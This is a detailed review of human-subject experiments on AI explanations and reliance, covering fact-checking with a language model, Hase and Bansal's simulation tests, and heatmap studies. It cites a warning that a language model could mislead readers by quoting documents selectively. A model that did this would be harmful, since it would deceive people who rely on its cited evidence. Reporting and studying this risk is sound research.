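On average, the forcing designs helped people more if they scored high on Need for Cognition, a personality trait that reflects how much someone enjoys demanding thought. In the maze experiments, an exploratory analysis of the medium mazes suggested that the drawn route, an easy explanation, made less difference to people who scored high. Both findings would make sense if forcing designs help people who are willing to think hard, and a drawn route spares other people that effort. However, the planned test in the large mazes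 found no clear relationship with the trait, so this is only a possibility.

Most of the studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed had people answer before seeing the model's answer, as in the "update" design. Answering first is itself a forcing function, and it may make people more careful than they would be with an ordinary product that shows its answer at once. If so, these studies underestimate overreliance in daily use.

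Interventions meant to make people's reliance more appropriate don't reliably help either. Raees and Papangelis looked at studies that had tried explanations, changes to the interface and other means. They counted seven studies with positive effects, five with negative effects and six with no explicit effect.

### Written reasons and the evidence behind them

Language models can write fluent reasons for a wrong answer as easily as for a right one. But if the reasons cite documents, a reader can check whether the documents support the answer. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) studied how people use both the model's reasons and the documents in fact-checking.

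The researchers used Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, a mid-sized open language model, to judge claims from fact-checking websites. One claim was that a windmill could spin until it falls apart without producing as much energy as it took to build. For each claim, the 208 participants saw the model's verdict and how certain it was, and could open two documents on which the model had based its verdict. The researchers removed the names of the sources and told participants to treat the documents as reasonably reliable.

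Participants each judged eight claims, and the model was wrong about four of them. One group got no explanation of the model's verdicts. A second group read reasons for each verdict, with quotations from the documents. A third read an explanation of the model's uncertainty that showed where the claim and the documents agreed or conflicted.

For each claim, participants chose between using the model's verdict and doing more research. The researchers adopted this question after a pilot study in which people who had to answer true or false often read the documents and ignored the model. They also limited participants to five minutes per claim.

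| What participants saw besides the documents | Used correct verdicts | Used wrong verdicts | Opened every document |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict and certainty | 72.8% | 35.5% | 83% |
| The same, with reasons for the verdict | 76.1% | 39.5% | 57% |
| The same, with reasons for the uncertainty | 71.4% | 32.1% | 55% |

People in all three groups were 37 to 39 points more likely to use a correct verdict than a wrong one, compared with about five points for people who saw the label in Lai and Tan's experiment. The two figures are not strictly comparable, since people who rejected a verdict in this experiment only had to ask for more research. The model was also right on only four claims and wrong on four, and the four it got right may have been easier. For example, it correctly judged that a claim about a satanic-themed hotel opening in Texas was false.

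Warren and colleagues suggest that the documents enabled people to evaluate the model successfully, whichever explanation they saw. The experiment cannot test this, because everyone could open the documents. With the documents available, neither kind of explanation significantly changed how often people used the model's verdicts, right or wrong. However, the experiment could have missed a moderate effect. Each group made about 280 decisions on wrong verdicts, so a difference between two groups has a margin of error of roughly eight percentage points.

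Fewer people opened every document when they also had the model's written reasons, presumably because the reasons already quoted the relevant parts. That saves time but leaves the reader dependent on the model's choice of quotations. Sun (2026), whose thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* includes the experiment, warns that a model could mislead people by quoting documents selectively. This may also be harder to notice when the documents are longer or the model is more capable.

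Sun contrasts these results with earlier fact-checking studies, including one by Si and colleagues (2024), in which written explanations persuaded people of false conclusions. Those explanations summarised the case for a verdict in general terms, whereas the ones in this experiment included quotations from the documents and the effect of each on the verdict. Some participants used the quotations to find mistakes. One wrote that "by reading the explanations I could spot errors in the AI's logic". This fits Fok and Weld's argument, but the studies' results might also differ because of their claims, models or participants.

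Participants probably opened the documents more often because they were easy to reach. Nearly two-thirds opened both documents for every claim, and only three people never opened any. In earlier studies cited by Warren and colleagues, between 10% and 28% of people followed links to outside sources, which takes more effort than opening a box on the same page. However, participants could use the documents only to check whether the model had read them correctly. They complained that they couldn't judge the documents without knowing who had written them, and some trusted passages more because they contained statistics.

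After the task, participants rated their trust in the AI in a questionnaire. Those who trusted it more reported using its explanations more often (a correlation of 0.26) and the documents less often (−0.29). Both relationships are weak, with trust accounting for only 7% to 8% of the variation in reported use. The questionnaire measured attitudes, not how often people actually followed the AI, but Sun calls the trust ratings "subjective reliance", which makes it appear that people who used the explanations more relied on the AI more, and that people who used the documents more relied on it less.

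Sun also reports that participants agreed with the AI 50% of the time when they reported using the documents, and 64% of the time when they did not. Participants chose when to use the documents, so this difference does not show that reading evidence protects people from overreliance. Someone who already doubted a verdict had more reason to check the documents, and one participant said, "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed". The comparison also combines correct and wrong verdicts, so some of the lower agreement may have come from people rejecting correct ones.

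## Which explanations helped people predict a model in Hase and Bansal's experiment?

In the experiments on hotel reviews, car prices and mazes, people answered questions about the reviews, cars or mazes with a model's help. Hase and Bansal instead had people predict a model's output, including its mistakes. Other researchers had run such simulation tests before 2020, but Hase and Bansal thought none had separated the effect of explanations from other things that could help people predict correctly. They designed much of their experiment to address weaknesses they saw in three earlier studies.

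### Problems with earlier simulation tests

Nguyen (2018), in *Comparing Automatic and Human Evaluation of Local Explanations for Text Classification*, showed crowdworkers movie reviews and had them guess whether a small neural network had labelled each one positive or negative. Highlights marked the words that had influenced the network most. In one review, a Steve Martin fan complains that one of his films has no laughs, but the network labelled the review positive, partly because of the words "funniest" and "hilarious". A participant who sees those two words highlighted can guess "positive" at once, but she learns little that would help her predict the network's label for another review without highlights.

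Other participants saw highlights on randomly chosen words, and they seem to have judged the review's sentiment instead of predicting the network's label. On positive reviews with ten random words highlighted, they guessed "positive" about 65% of the time, regardless of the network's label. Their guesses therefore matched the label 65.2% of the time when it was correct and 35.5% of the time when it was wrong. Highlighting the ten words whose deletion changed the network's output most revealed much of the answer, and these figures rose to 93.2% and 78.1%.

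*Evaluating Explanations* (2020) describes an extreme case of this leakage. Two programs trained to communicate through explanations could settle on a trivial code, with a full stop for positive texts and a comma for negative ones. The receiving program would then predict every label correctly, even though the explanations contained no reasons for the labels. Hase and Bansal's forward test rules this out because the inputs people are tested on are separate from the ones that were explained.

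Later researchers have not always kept that separation. In *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation*, Chen, Johnson and colleagues (2022) based a test on Hase and Bansal's but replaced the participants with a program. The program received an explanation of each input and had to predict the input's label. They treat its accuracy as a measure of the predictive information in the explanation, so an explanation that simply stated the label would get a perfect score.

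Nguyen's random highlights also show why a simulation test needs enough of the model's mistakes. Nguyen had already ensured this by sampling up to 50 texts from each of four groups, defined by whether the text was positive or negative and whether the network had labelled it correctly. Hase and Bansal used equal numbers from all four groups, so a participant who always gives the correct label scores only 50%, as does one who always answers "positive".

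People can also raise their accuracy by choosing which questions to answer. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018), in *Anchors*, tested their rule-based method, Anchor, on 26 students with some training in machine learning. The students saw ten of a model's predictions and then predicted its output for ten new people. They did this again after seeing one explanation, and again after two. The model predicted income in one task and whether a released prisoner would be rearrested in another. Ribeiro and colleagues told the students to answer only if they were very confident and otherwise to choose "I don't know", and measured accuracy only on the questions the students answered.

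The last column of this table gives a rough estimate of what the students would have scored if they had flipped a coin each time instead of answering "I don't know". This estimate is not in the paper.

| Task and help | Questions answered | Right when they answered | With coin flips for the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income, no explanation | 79.6% | 54.8% | 53.8% |
| Income, one LIME explanation | 89.2% | 68.3% | 66.3% |
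| Income, one Anchor rule | 43.1% | 100.0% | 71.6% |
| Rearrest, no explanation | 63.5% | 83.1% | 71.0% |
| Rearrest, one LIME explanation | 55.4% | 98.1% | 76.6% |
| Rearrest, one Anchor rule | 24.6% | 97.8% | 61.8% |

Students who had seen one Anchor rule were almost always right when they answered, but they skipped most of the questions. In the rearrest task, LIME users were just as accurate and answered more than twice as many questions. If the Anchor users had answered the skipped questions by coin flip, they would have scored nine points below students with no explanation. Students would probably do better than chance on those questions, but a rule that covers few cases can look excellent if people may skip the rest.

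Hase and Bansal therefore made participants answer every question. This has a drawback, because part of understanding a model is knowing when you can't predict it. Ribeiro and colleagues argued that people who confidently expect the wrong output can hardly claim to understand a model, but when participants have to answer every question, researchers can't tell a confident mistake from a guess.

Hase and Bansal also compared people's predictions after seeing examples with explanations to their predictions after seeing the same examples without them. They wrote that no earlier evaluation had included this control, but one had come close. In *Do Explanations make VQA Models more Predictable to a Human?* (2018), Chandrasekaran, Prabhu and colleagues had 280 Mechanical Turk workers predict how a neural network would respond to questions about pictures. Some workers predicted whether it would answer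 correctly, and others predicted its exact answer.

Practising on 50 pictures, with the correct response shown after each guess, raised accuracy by 13 points for workers who predicted whether the network would succeed or fail, and from 21.3% to 51.1% for those who predicted its exact answer. Adding explanations, such as heatmaps of the parts of the picture that the network had used, made no significant difference. Chandrasekaran and colleagues also showed explanations only during practice, which avoids leakage, and again found no significant difference. So at least one of Hase and Bansal's four precautions wasn't new, though they were the first to combine all four.

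### How the two tests worked

Hase and Bansal trained two small neural networks. One classified single-sentence excerpts from movie reviews as positive or negative, with 80.9% accuracy. The other used census data from the Adult dataset to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year, with 83.5% accuracy.

The forward test had four phases.

1. Participants read 16 examples, each with its true label and the model's prediction but no explanation.
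2. They predicted the model's output for 16 or 32 new inputs, depending on how much time they had. They could not look back at the examples.
3. They returned to the same 16 examples, now with explanations.
4. They predicted the model's output for the same new inputs again.

The counterfactual test had two rounds. In the first, participants saw 16 or 32 inputs, each with its true label and the model's prediction, and predicted the model's output for an altered version of each input. In the second, they made the same predictions again and also saw an explanation of the model's prediction for each original input.

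Hase and Bansal created the altered versions by changing one to three facts about a person, or by replacing up to about five words in a review with words that tend to occur in similar contexts. For half the questions, they chose an alteration that changed the model's prediction, so a participant who always expected the prediction to stay the same would score 50%.

The tests used balanced questions, so the scores don't show how often people would predict the models correctly in everyday use. The models made mistakes on fewer than one in five inputs, but mistakes made up half of the forward test.

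Hase and Bansal recruited 32 undergraduates who had taken at least one course in computer science or statistics, because several of the explanations involve probabilities. The students took the tests in person for $15 an hour. Hase and Bansal excluded two who failed a screening test and one who finished suspiciously fast, which left 29. Ten of these came back for a second test with different data and a different kind of explanation. The 39 tests produced 2,166 responses, spread over ten conditions (five kinds of explanation for each of the two tasks).

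### Anchor, Decision Boundary, Prototype and Composite

One of the five kinds of explanation was LIME, which showed the five words or facts it had selected, their weights and the resulting prediction.

**Anchor.** Ribeiro and colleagues designed Anchor because a LIME explanation doesn't show which other inputs it applies to. In one of their examples, LIME gives "not" a positive weight in a sentence that contains "not bad". A reader might wrongly apply that weight to a sentence that contains "not good". An anchor states its own limits: if "not" and "bad" are both present, the model will almost certainly predict "positive". Formally, a rule *A* is an anchor for an input *x* if *x* satisfies the rule and

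$$\mathbb{E}_{z\sim D(z\mid A)}\bigl[\mathbb{1}(f(z)=f(x))\bigr]\ge\tau$$

Here *z* is a randomly altered copy of *x* that still satisfies the rule, and *f* is the model. The model must give at least a share τ of these copies the same label as the original. Ribeiro and colleagues set τ at 95%. The algorithm starts with an empty rule and adds one condition at a time. It keeps the most promising candidates at each step and gives priority to rules that cover more inputs.

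An anchor rule can become very long when the model's predicted probability is close to 0.5. For a man whose predicted probability of a high salary was 0.57, the rule had nine conditions, including his race, age range, education and occupation. It was accurate but would apply to few other people.

The **Decision Boundary** method, which Hase and Bansal adapted from techniques for images, shows a small change that would reverse the model's prediction. Their program makes 10,000 altered copies of an input and, from those that reverse the prediction, picks the one with the fewest changes. It then makes those changes one at a time, always choosing the one that moves the model's scores least, so that the prediction flips as late as possible. Participants saw up to four of the last steps, with the model's scores at each.

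**Prototype.** To find the stored case, or prototype, whose label it will copy, a prototype model uses a neural network *g* to turn the input into a list of numbers, which we can picture as a point in space. The score for a class *c* is

$$f(x)_c=\max_{p_k\in P_c} a\bigl(g(x),p_k\bigr),\qquad a(z,p_k)=e^{-\lVert z-p_k\rVert^2}$$

where *P<sub>c</sub>* is the set of prototypes for that class and *a* measures similarity, from 1 for identical points down towards 0 for distant ones. Suppose the squared distance from a review to the nearest positive prototype is 0.2, and to the nearest negative one 0.9. The scores are 0.82 and 0.41, so the model predicts "positive". Only the closest prototype in each class counts, so the label would stay the same even if many other negative prototypes were only slightly further away than the nearest one.

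Participants saw the closest prototype, its similarity score and up to six words or facts that contributed most to that score. Because the prototypes are part of the model, these participants predicted a different network from those who saw LIME or Anchor. The prototype network was nearly as accurate as the original, with 80.6% on reviews and 81.9% on income. But even if its explanations make it easier to predict, a post-hoc explanation might not help people predict the original network.

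**Composite** combined LIME, Anchor, the last step of Decision Boundary and a prototype. Hase and Bansal hoped the four would complement one another. For this condition, they built the prototype model on the original network's internal representation of the inputs and kept that representation fixed, so that the prototypes would reflect the network participants had to predict.

### Changes in accuracy

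Before seeing explanations, participants predicted the review model correctly 62.7% of the time and the income model 70.7% of the time. The table shows how many percentage points each kind of explanation added, with forward and counterfactual questions combined. The figures after ± give the 95% confidence interval.

| Explanation | Movie reviews | *p* | Income | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | +0.99 ± 9.58 | 0.834 | **+11.25 ± 8.83** | 0.014 |
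| Anchor | +1.71 ± 9.43 | 0.704 | +5.01 ± 8.58 | 0.234 |
| Prototype | +3.68 ± 9.67 | 0.421 | +1.68 ± 10.07 | 0.711 |
| Decision Boundary | −1.93 ± 13.25 | 0.756 | +5.27 ± 10.08 | 0.271 |
| Composite | +3.80 ± 11.09 | 0.486 | +0.33 ± 10.30 | 0.952 |

Only LIME on the income data produced a significant gain. A second table divides the same responses by type of test, with the two tasks combined. Participants' accuracy started at 69.7% in the forward test and 63.1% in the counterfactual test.

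| Explanation | Forward test | *p* | Counterfactual test | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | +5.70 ± 9.05 | 0.197 | +5.25 ± 10.59 | 0.309 |
| Anchor | +0.86 ± 10.48 | 0.869 | +5.66 ± 7.91 | 0.140 |
| Prototype | −2.64 ± 9.59 | 0.566 | **+9.53 ± 8.55** | 0.032 |
| Decision Boundary | −0.92 ± 11.87 | 0.876 | +2.48 ± 11.62 | 0.667 |
| Composite | −2.07 ± 8.51 | 0.618 | +7.36 ± 9.38 | 0.122 |

Here, only Prototype produced a significant gain, and only in the counterfactual test. Hase and Bansal suggest that people may need to see Prototype's explanations next to the input in question, as they do in the counterfactual test but not in the forward test.

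Hase and Bansal say that LIME improved both forward and counterfactual simulation for the income task. But the published figure combines the two kinds of question, so a large gain on one could hide a small gain on the other. The same applies to their statement that Prototype did well in counterfactual tests on both tasks.

LIME may work better on the income data because it lists the same kinds of facts about every person. If LIME shows that being married raises the predicted income of several people, a participant can apply that to the next married person. But a word that mattered in one short review may not appear in any of the test reviews. Hase and Bansal did not test whether this is the reason.

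Combining four explanations, a method called Composite, brought no clear benefit. It had the highest estimate for reviews, but even then participants would predict the model correctly only 66.5% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing.

### One review that participants got right and one that they did not

Hase and Bansal looked at individual questions to see how an explanation might help. In one question from the counterfactual test, the model had labelled the review "Pretty much sucks, but has a funny moment or two" as positive. It gave the same label to the altered version, "Mostly just bothers, but looks a funny moment or two". Participants who saw LIME or Prototype explanations got better at predicting the label of the altered version, with three of their six answers right in the first round and five in the second.

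LIME gave positive weights to "funny" and "moment", which the alteration kept. The main negative word was "sucks", with a weight of −0.23, and "bothers" has a similar meaning. It was therefore reasonable to expect the same label. Prototype showed a review with a similar structure: "*Murders by Numbers* isn't a great movie, but it's a perfectly acceptable widget". It marked "but" and "funny" as important, and the altered version kept both.

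The explanations did not help participants with another review, which the model had labelled positive: "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events". The altered version was "A teary film, simple in form but vibrant with devoid events", which the model labelled negative. After participants saw explanations, seven of their 13 answers were right, and accuracy did not rise above its first-round level for any method.

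- **Anchor** gave the rule that a review containing "bittersweet" is positive. The altered review no longer contained the word, so the rule did not apply. An anchor gives conditions that are sufficient for a prediction, but doesn't show what happens when they are absent.
- **LIME** gave five words weights smaller than 0.04, against a baseline of 0.91 in favour of "positive". Three of the five were the words that changed. Nothing in those tiny weights suggested that replacing them would reverse the label.
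- **Decision Boundary** showed a different negative version: "A sappy film, simple in link but unique with human events". Participants had no way to tell whether "teary" and "vibrant" would affect the model as "sappy" and "unique" had.
- **Prototype** showed a review that praised a first-time director for his handling of a sappy screenplay, but marked no words as important. Participants couldn't see why the model considered the two reviews similar.

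Hase and Bansal conclude that better explanations would need to distinguish what is sufficient for a prediction from what is necessary, and show which similarities between two cases affect the model's prediction. In their talk, they also suggest that individual words are probably a poor unit for explaining a text model. These examples illustrate how explanations can succeed or fail, but a change from three correct answers to five could easily be luck.

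Participants also rated, from 1 to 7, how well each explanation showed them why the system had reached its prediction. LIME received the highest average rating for both reviews (4.78) and income (5.36), and Composite came second for both (4.47 and 5.10).

Explanations with higher ratings did not reliably go with more correct answers. Hase and Bansal estimate that a rating of 5 instead of 4 came with a change in accuracy of between −2.9 and +5.2 points for reviews, and between −2.6 and +5.3 points for income. Both ranges include zero, but they don't rule out a useful relationship, since a gain of five points per step would add up over a seven-point scale.

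### How strong is the evidence?

The two significant effects are weaker evidence than their *p*-values suggest. The tables contain 20 comparisons, so at a 5% significance threshold we would expect about one false positive even if no explanation worked. Both tables also use the same responses, so false positives would tend to occur together.

The published *p*-values don't account for the number of comparisons. The Bonferroni correction does this by multiplying each *p*-value by that number. Counting only the ten comparisons in the same table, LIME's 0.014 becomes 0.14 and Prototype's 0.032 becomes 0.32, so neither is significant. The correction is strict, and failing it doesn't show that the effects are false, but the experiment alone can't establish them.

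Both effects also come from very few people. LIME's gain on the income data is based on 179 responses. One person could give at most 64 in a test, so three people could have supplied them all. Hase and Bansal calculated their intervals with a block bootstrap, which repeatedly resamples participants and questions from the data to see how much the result varies. This accounts for the similarity between one person's answers, but we can't learn much about how people in general differ from a handful of participants.

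The 18 results that were not significant are no more conclusive. A common rule of thumb gives the number of independent responses per group needed for an 80% chance of detecting a difference *d* from a starting accuracy *p*:

$$n\approx\frac{16\,p(1-p)}{d^2}=\frac{16\times0.65\times0.35}{0.05^2}\approx1{,}450$$

That is the number needed to detect a gain of five percentage points from 65%. Hase and Bansal had between 179 and 320 responses per condition. Comparing each person's answers before and after the explanations reduced the number they needed relative to the formula, but taking many answers from each person increased it.

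Their confidence intervals reflect both adjustments, so they better show what the experiment could detect. For an 80% chance of a significant result, the true effect has to be about 1.4 times the figure after ±. Across the two tables, that means effects of 11 to 19 points. A real gain of five points would usually not have been statistically significant. If it had been, the estimate would have been far too high, since LIME's gain on the income data had to be nearly nine points to reach significance.

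Practice is another possible cause of the gains. In the second round, participants were answering the same questions again, and in the forward test they had read the 16 examples twice. Hase and Bansal write that any improvement in that round must come from the explanations, because nothing else changed. But no group repeated the test without explanations, so the experiment can't show how much people would have improved anyway. Chandrasekaran and colleagues found that people can learn a lot about a model from examples alone, although their workers received feedback on every practice guess.

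The results give some indirect evidence about whether practice improved people's predictions. Weighted by the number of responses, the published changes across all five kinds of explanation average −0.1 points on the forward test and +6.1 points on the counterfactual test. If answering the same questions twice generally helped, the forward scores should have risen too, unless tiredness or forgetting cancelled the benefit. The counterfactual improvement may be real, since its margin of error is roughly four or five points if we treat the five conditions as independent. It could mean that most explanations help when people can see them beside the question, or that a second look helps more when the original input and the model's prediction are on the screen.

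Hase and Bansal considered one other source of false gains. People who do unusually badly in one round tend to do better in the next by chance alone. This is unlikely to explain the largest gains, because they came from conditions in which people had started above the average or within 1.15 points of it.

Hase and Bansal urge caution about their results because the intervals are wide, and they accept that some of the other methods may help too. They acknowledge that their altered reviews are often unnatural, with phrases such as "vibrant with devoid events". They kept such sentences because a model will respond to them in some way, and they wanted to test its behaviour as broadly as possible. People's intuitions about language may be less useful for these sentences than for real reviews.

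The comparison between methods may also have been unfair to LIME and Anchor. Everyone studied 16 explained examples at their own pace, but Hase and Bansal could have given each method the same reading time instead. They could also have chosen examples that covered as much of the model's behaviour as possible, as the inventors of LIME and Anchor recommend. They didn't because the selection procedures don't work for Decision Boundary or Prototype. Choosing examples this way might not have helped much, since it did no better than random selection in Lai and colleagues' hotel tutorials.

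Finally, some participants found it hard to remember what they had learned from the examples when making predictions. The forward test may therefore have measured memory as well as understanding, which could hide the benefit of explanations that people understood but then forgot. Arora, Pruthi and colleagues (2021), in *Explain, Edit, and Understand*, later tried to reduce this problem by giving people one test question after every two training examples.

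## Have later experiments on predicting models found the same?

Hase and Bansal's experiment left open whether most explanations fail to help people predict a model, or whether 29 students were too few to show a benefit. Later experiments had more participants, and most compared a group that saw explanations with a separate group that did not, so practice could not account for a gain. Several found little or no benefit. The large gains came in tasks where people could learn something short about the model and reuse it.

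### Heatmaps on photographs

In *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020), Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues asked 64 people with a technical background to predict whether the neural network VGG16 would detect a cat or a horse in 14 photographs. Beside each photograph, participants saw 12 similar ones with the network's results: six correct detections, three misses and three false alarms. For each of these examples, half the participants also saw a saliency map, a heatmap of the pixels that counted for or against the animal. The test photographs had no maps, so the maps could not reveal the answer.

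People with maps predicted 60.7% of the results correctly, and people without them predicted 55.1% (*p* = 0.045). The gain is less than one photograph in 14, and its 95% interval, calculated from the spread of the scores, runs from almost zero to about 11 points.

Both groups also did worse than someone who always answered "yes" would have done. The network reported the animal in ten of the 14 test photographs, correctly in six and wrongly in four, so always answering "yes" would have scored 71.4%. Participants seem to have expected the network to be right. They predicted a correct result 67.3% of the time, although it was correct on only 42.9% of the photographs. As a result, they predicted 79.4% of its correct detections, but only 46.9% of its false alarms and 36.7% of its misses.

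The maps did change what people noticed. Participants named the features they thought the network responded to. Among people who saw maps, 83.9% of the features named were things a map could highlight, such as legs or ears, compared with 54.6% among people who saw no maps. Alqaraawi and colleagues suspect that maps may draw attention away from properties such as brightness and contrast, which a map cannot link to particular pixels.

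### Huskies, leaves and foxes

A larger experiment found that the same kind of heatmap can be very useful for one task and useless for another. Colin, Fel and colleagues (*What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, 2021) recruited 1,150 Mechanical Turk workers and analysed the answers of the 723 who passed their checks. Each person worked on one task with one kind of heatmap or none, which left about 30 people per group. In each of three rounds, participants studied five images with the network's output, then predicted its output for seven new images without heatmaps. They could look back at the studied images, so the test depended less on memory than Hase and Bansal's.

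The three tasks used different networks and images.

- **Huskies and wolves.** The researchers trained a network on biased photographs, so that it relied on the background, such as snow or grass, and not on the animal. It was wrong about half the images that participants saw.
- **Leaves.** The network sorted leaves from two plant families that people can't tell apart by shape, so participants had to notice details such as the veins or the edge.
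- **Foxes.** The network often confused kit foxes with red foxes, and was again wrong about half the images.

Colin and colleagues tested six kinds of heatmap. Grad-CAM marks broad regions, and occlusion measures how the output changes when parts of the image are covered. The other four start from the gradient, which measures how much the output would change if a pixel changed slightly. A control group saw a map of visually striking areas that did not depend on the network.

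The table gives average accuracy over the three rounds, calculated from the published score for each round. Bold figures mark heatmaps that were significantly better than showing no heatmap.

| Heatmap during training | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.6% | 75.2% | 59.9% |
| Unrelated to the network | 58.6% | 76.7% | 56.1% |
| Grad-CAM | **82.5%** | 82.6% | 53.7% |
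| Occlusion | **74.9%** | 82.6% | 55.4% |
| SmoothGrad | **74.0%** | **85.0%** | 55.6% |
| Integrated gradients | 71.1% | **83.4%** | 58.7% |
| Gradient times input | 65.7% | 79.6% | 56.7% |
| Plain gradient | 65.6% | **84.8%** | 60.0% |

The unrelated map did not clearly help people in any task. In Lai and Tan's experiment, random highlights had made people follow the label more often, but Colin and colleagues' participants had no label to follow during the test, so they could improve only by learning something about the network.

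Colin and colleagues found that neither poor faithfulness nor the complexity of the heatmaps explained why every heatmap failed on the foxes. They measured faithfulness by how far the network's score fell as they removed the pixels that a heatmap ranked highest. Some of the heatmaps that did best on this measure were among the least useful for huskies and leaves.

They did find that the highlighted regions looked most alike across the two classes in the fox task. A heatmap shows which region matters but not which feature of it, so a participant who sees a fox's ears marked still doesn't know whether the network responds to their shape or their size. This explanation is plausible, but with only three tasks, anything else that sets the fox task apart would fit the results equally well.

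### Explanations of the test image itself

Other researchers have shown people an explanation of the same image they are being tested on. Labarta, Kulicheva and colleagues (2024), in *Study on the Helpfulness of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, showed 139 people, many of them students, an image with its true label and one explanation, and asked them whether a network had classified the image correctly, without showing them its prediction. The networks, VGG16 and AlexNet (another older image classifier), were right half the time.

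People scored 69.8% when the explanation was the network's confidence in its top answers. They scored 60.3% with Grad-CAM and less with the other four heatmaps, down to 53.2% with integrated gradients. The experiment had no group without explanations, so the only baseline is the 50% expected from guessing.

Some heatmaps also made people more willing to believe the network than others. With Grad-CAM, participants recognised 78.4% of the network's correct predictions but about 42% of its mistakes. With SHAP, another attribution method, they recognised 33.5% of the correct predictions and 78.1% of the mistakes.

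*HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) reports 19 studies of visual explanations, each with 50 Mechanical Turk workers. In one task, participants saw a single prediction with its explanation and judged whether the prediction was correct. For a network that classified birds into 200 species, people who saw Grad-CAM heatmaps believed 72.4% of the correct predictions and 67.2% of the wrong ones.

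In another task, participants saw four possible answers side by side, each with its own heatmap but without the species' name. They picked the answer they thought was correct and the one they thought the network had chosen. People shown neither names nor explanations could only have guessed, so Kim and colleagues compared the scores with chance, which is 25%.

| Heatmap and question | Network right | Network wrong |
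|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM: which answer is correct? | 71.2% | 26.4% |
| Grad-CAM: which did the network choose? | 69.2% | 53.6% |
| BagNet: which answer is correct? | 45.6% | 32.0% |
| BagNet: which did the network choose? | 50.4% | 30.0% |

With Grad-CAM, people could often tell which answer the network had chosen, even when that answer was wrong. But they were poor at judging whether the answer was correct, and when it was wrong, they picked the right species about as often as they would have by guessing.

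The BagNet results show that when an explanation leaks a model's answer, it helps people predict that answer only if they can spot it. BagNet is a network that adds up the evidence in each heatmap and chooses the class with the highest total, so its answer is always the one with the strongest colours. People still missed the network's answer about half the time when it was right and 70% of the time when it was wrong, probably because the four heatmaps looked so similar.

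Kim and colleagues also tested two prototype models, which compare parts of a bird with stored image patches. People picked the correct species 54.5% of the time with one and 33.8% with the other. *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) argues that this test was unfair because the display split the prototypes by class and hid their activation values, which is not how many such models work.

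Participants valued the explanations despite their own modest scores. They said a model without explanations would need to be 6.2 points more accurate before they would prefer it for low-risk uses, and 10.9 points more accurate for high-risk ones.

### Editing reviews to change a classifier's output

Arora and colleagues combined the deception task with the simulation test by asking people to predict whether classifiers would label hotel reviews as fake or genuine. They used Ott and colleagues' reviews. People do little better than chance at spotting the fakes in these reviews, so a participant's own opinion of a review is a poor guide to the classifier's label.

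The 173 Mechanical Turk workers each earned $20 plus bonuses for a 90-minute session with 20 training reviews and 10 test reviews.

1. They guessed whether the classifier had labelled it genuine or fake.
2. They edited the text to lower the classifier's confidence in its label, and saw the new label and confidence after each edit.

During training, most groups also saw highlights on important words, and the highlights changed as they edited. Nobody saw highlights during the test. Participants were not allowed to change the experience the review described. For example, they could replace "My husband and I" with "We", but not add that the staff were unfriendly.

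The two classifiers were a linear model like Lai and Tan's, which was 87.8% accurate, and BERT, which was 89.8% accurate. For BERT, the researchers tried LIME and integrated gradients, two local methods, which explain the prediction for one review at a time. They also had BERT label about 13,700 more reviews and trained a linear model on those labels as a simpler imitation of BERT. The imitation gave the same label as BERT for 88.2% of these reviews.

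One group saw highlights based on the imitation's word weights. Another saw the same highlights plus a list of the 20 words that counted most towards each label. The list is a global explanation because it describes how the model treats reviews in general.

| Explanation of BERT during training | Guessed BERT's label | Changed the label in the test | Lowered confidence in the test by |
|---|---|---|---|
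| None | 57.1% | 12.4% | 9.2 points |
| LIME | 56.4% | 7.7% | 6.1 points |
| Integrated gradients | 56.6% | 13.6% | 10.4 points |
| Imitation's weights | 60.5% | 21.3% | 14.9 points |
| Imitation's weights and word list | 55.7% | 31.6% | 23.6 points |

None of the explanations significantly improved people's guesses for either BERT or the linear model. The experiment could have missed a gain of a few points, particularly because the scores include guesses from early in training, before people had learned much.

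The differences between groups were clearer when people edited text. People who had seen the word list changed BERT's label 18.7 percentage points more often than people with no explanation (95% interval 10.8 to 26.6). Highlights from the imitation alone also seemed to help, but the effect was not statistically significant. Neither LIME nor integrated gradients improved people's edits in the test.

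People who had seen the linear model's word weights lowered its confidence by 8.9 points in the test, compared with 5.9 points for people who had not. Arora and colleagues call this difference significant, but the interval in their table runs from −0.2 to 6.0 points, which includes zero.

LIME failed even though people used its highlights. The first word participants replaced was in the most strongly highlighted fifth of the review 67.2% of the time. But editing these words lowered BERT's confidence less than editing the words highlighted by integrated gradients or the imitation. In Lai and colleagues' tutorials, LIME's words for BERT also helped people less than the fixed weights of a linear model.

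The word list also had the advantage of suggesting words to add, whereas a highlight can only mark words already in the review. In the test, 18.2% of participants' insertions and 17.3% of their deletions involved words from the list.

Arora and colleagues think that people could edit reviews without being able to predict labels because editing requires less knowledge. Someone who knows that "my" counts towards "fake" can delete it and lower the classifier's confidence. To predict the label, they also have to weigh "my" against everything else in the review.

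### When people can see the model's weights

Some models are simple enough for people to work out the output themselves. Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019) tested this with 1,000 participants in *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models* and found that accuracy fell as the calculation took more operations.

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues tested whether being able to predict a model's output makes people better at using the model. In the first of four experiments, 1,250 Mechanical Turk workers estimated New York City apartment prices, most of them with help from a linear model.

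The researchers randomly assigned participants to five groups. Two groups saw a model that used only the number of bathrooms and the floor area, and two saw a model that used eight facts. In each pair, only one group saw the model's weights. The fifth group had no model. Everyone saw all eight facts about each apartment, and the two models gave the same rounded predictions for the ordinary apartments, so the four groups with a model differed only in how the screen presented it.

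After ten practice apartments, participants estimated what the model would predict for each of 12 new ones. They then saw its prediction and gave their own estimate of the price. People who saw the two-fact model's weights estimated its predictions much better than the other groups did, by roughly 0.9 standard deviations, judging from the published test statistics. This is not surprising, since they had everything they needed to calculate the answer. People who saw all eight weights did worst, even though they could have calculated it too.

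Predicting the model better did not help people use it better. On ordinary apartments, people who saw the two weights followed the model no more closely than people who saw the eight-fact model without its weights. On average, participants would have been more accurate if they had copied the model.

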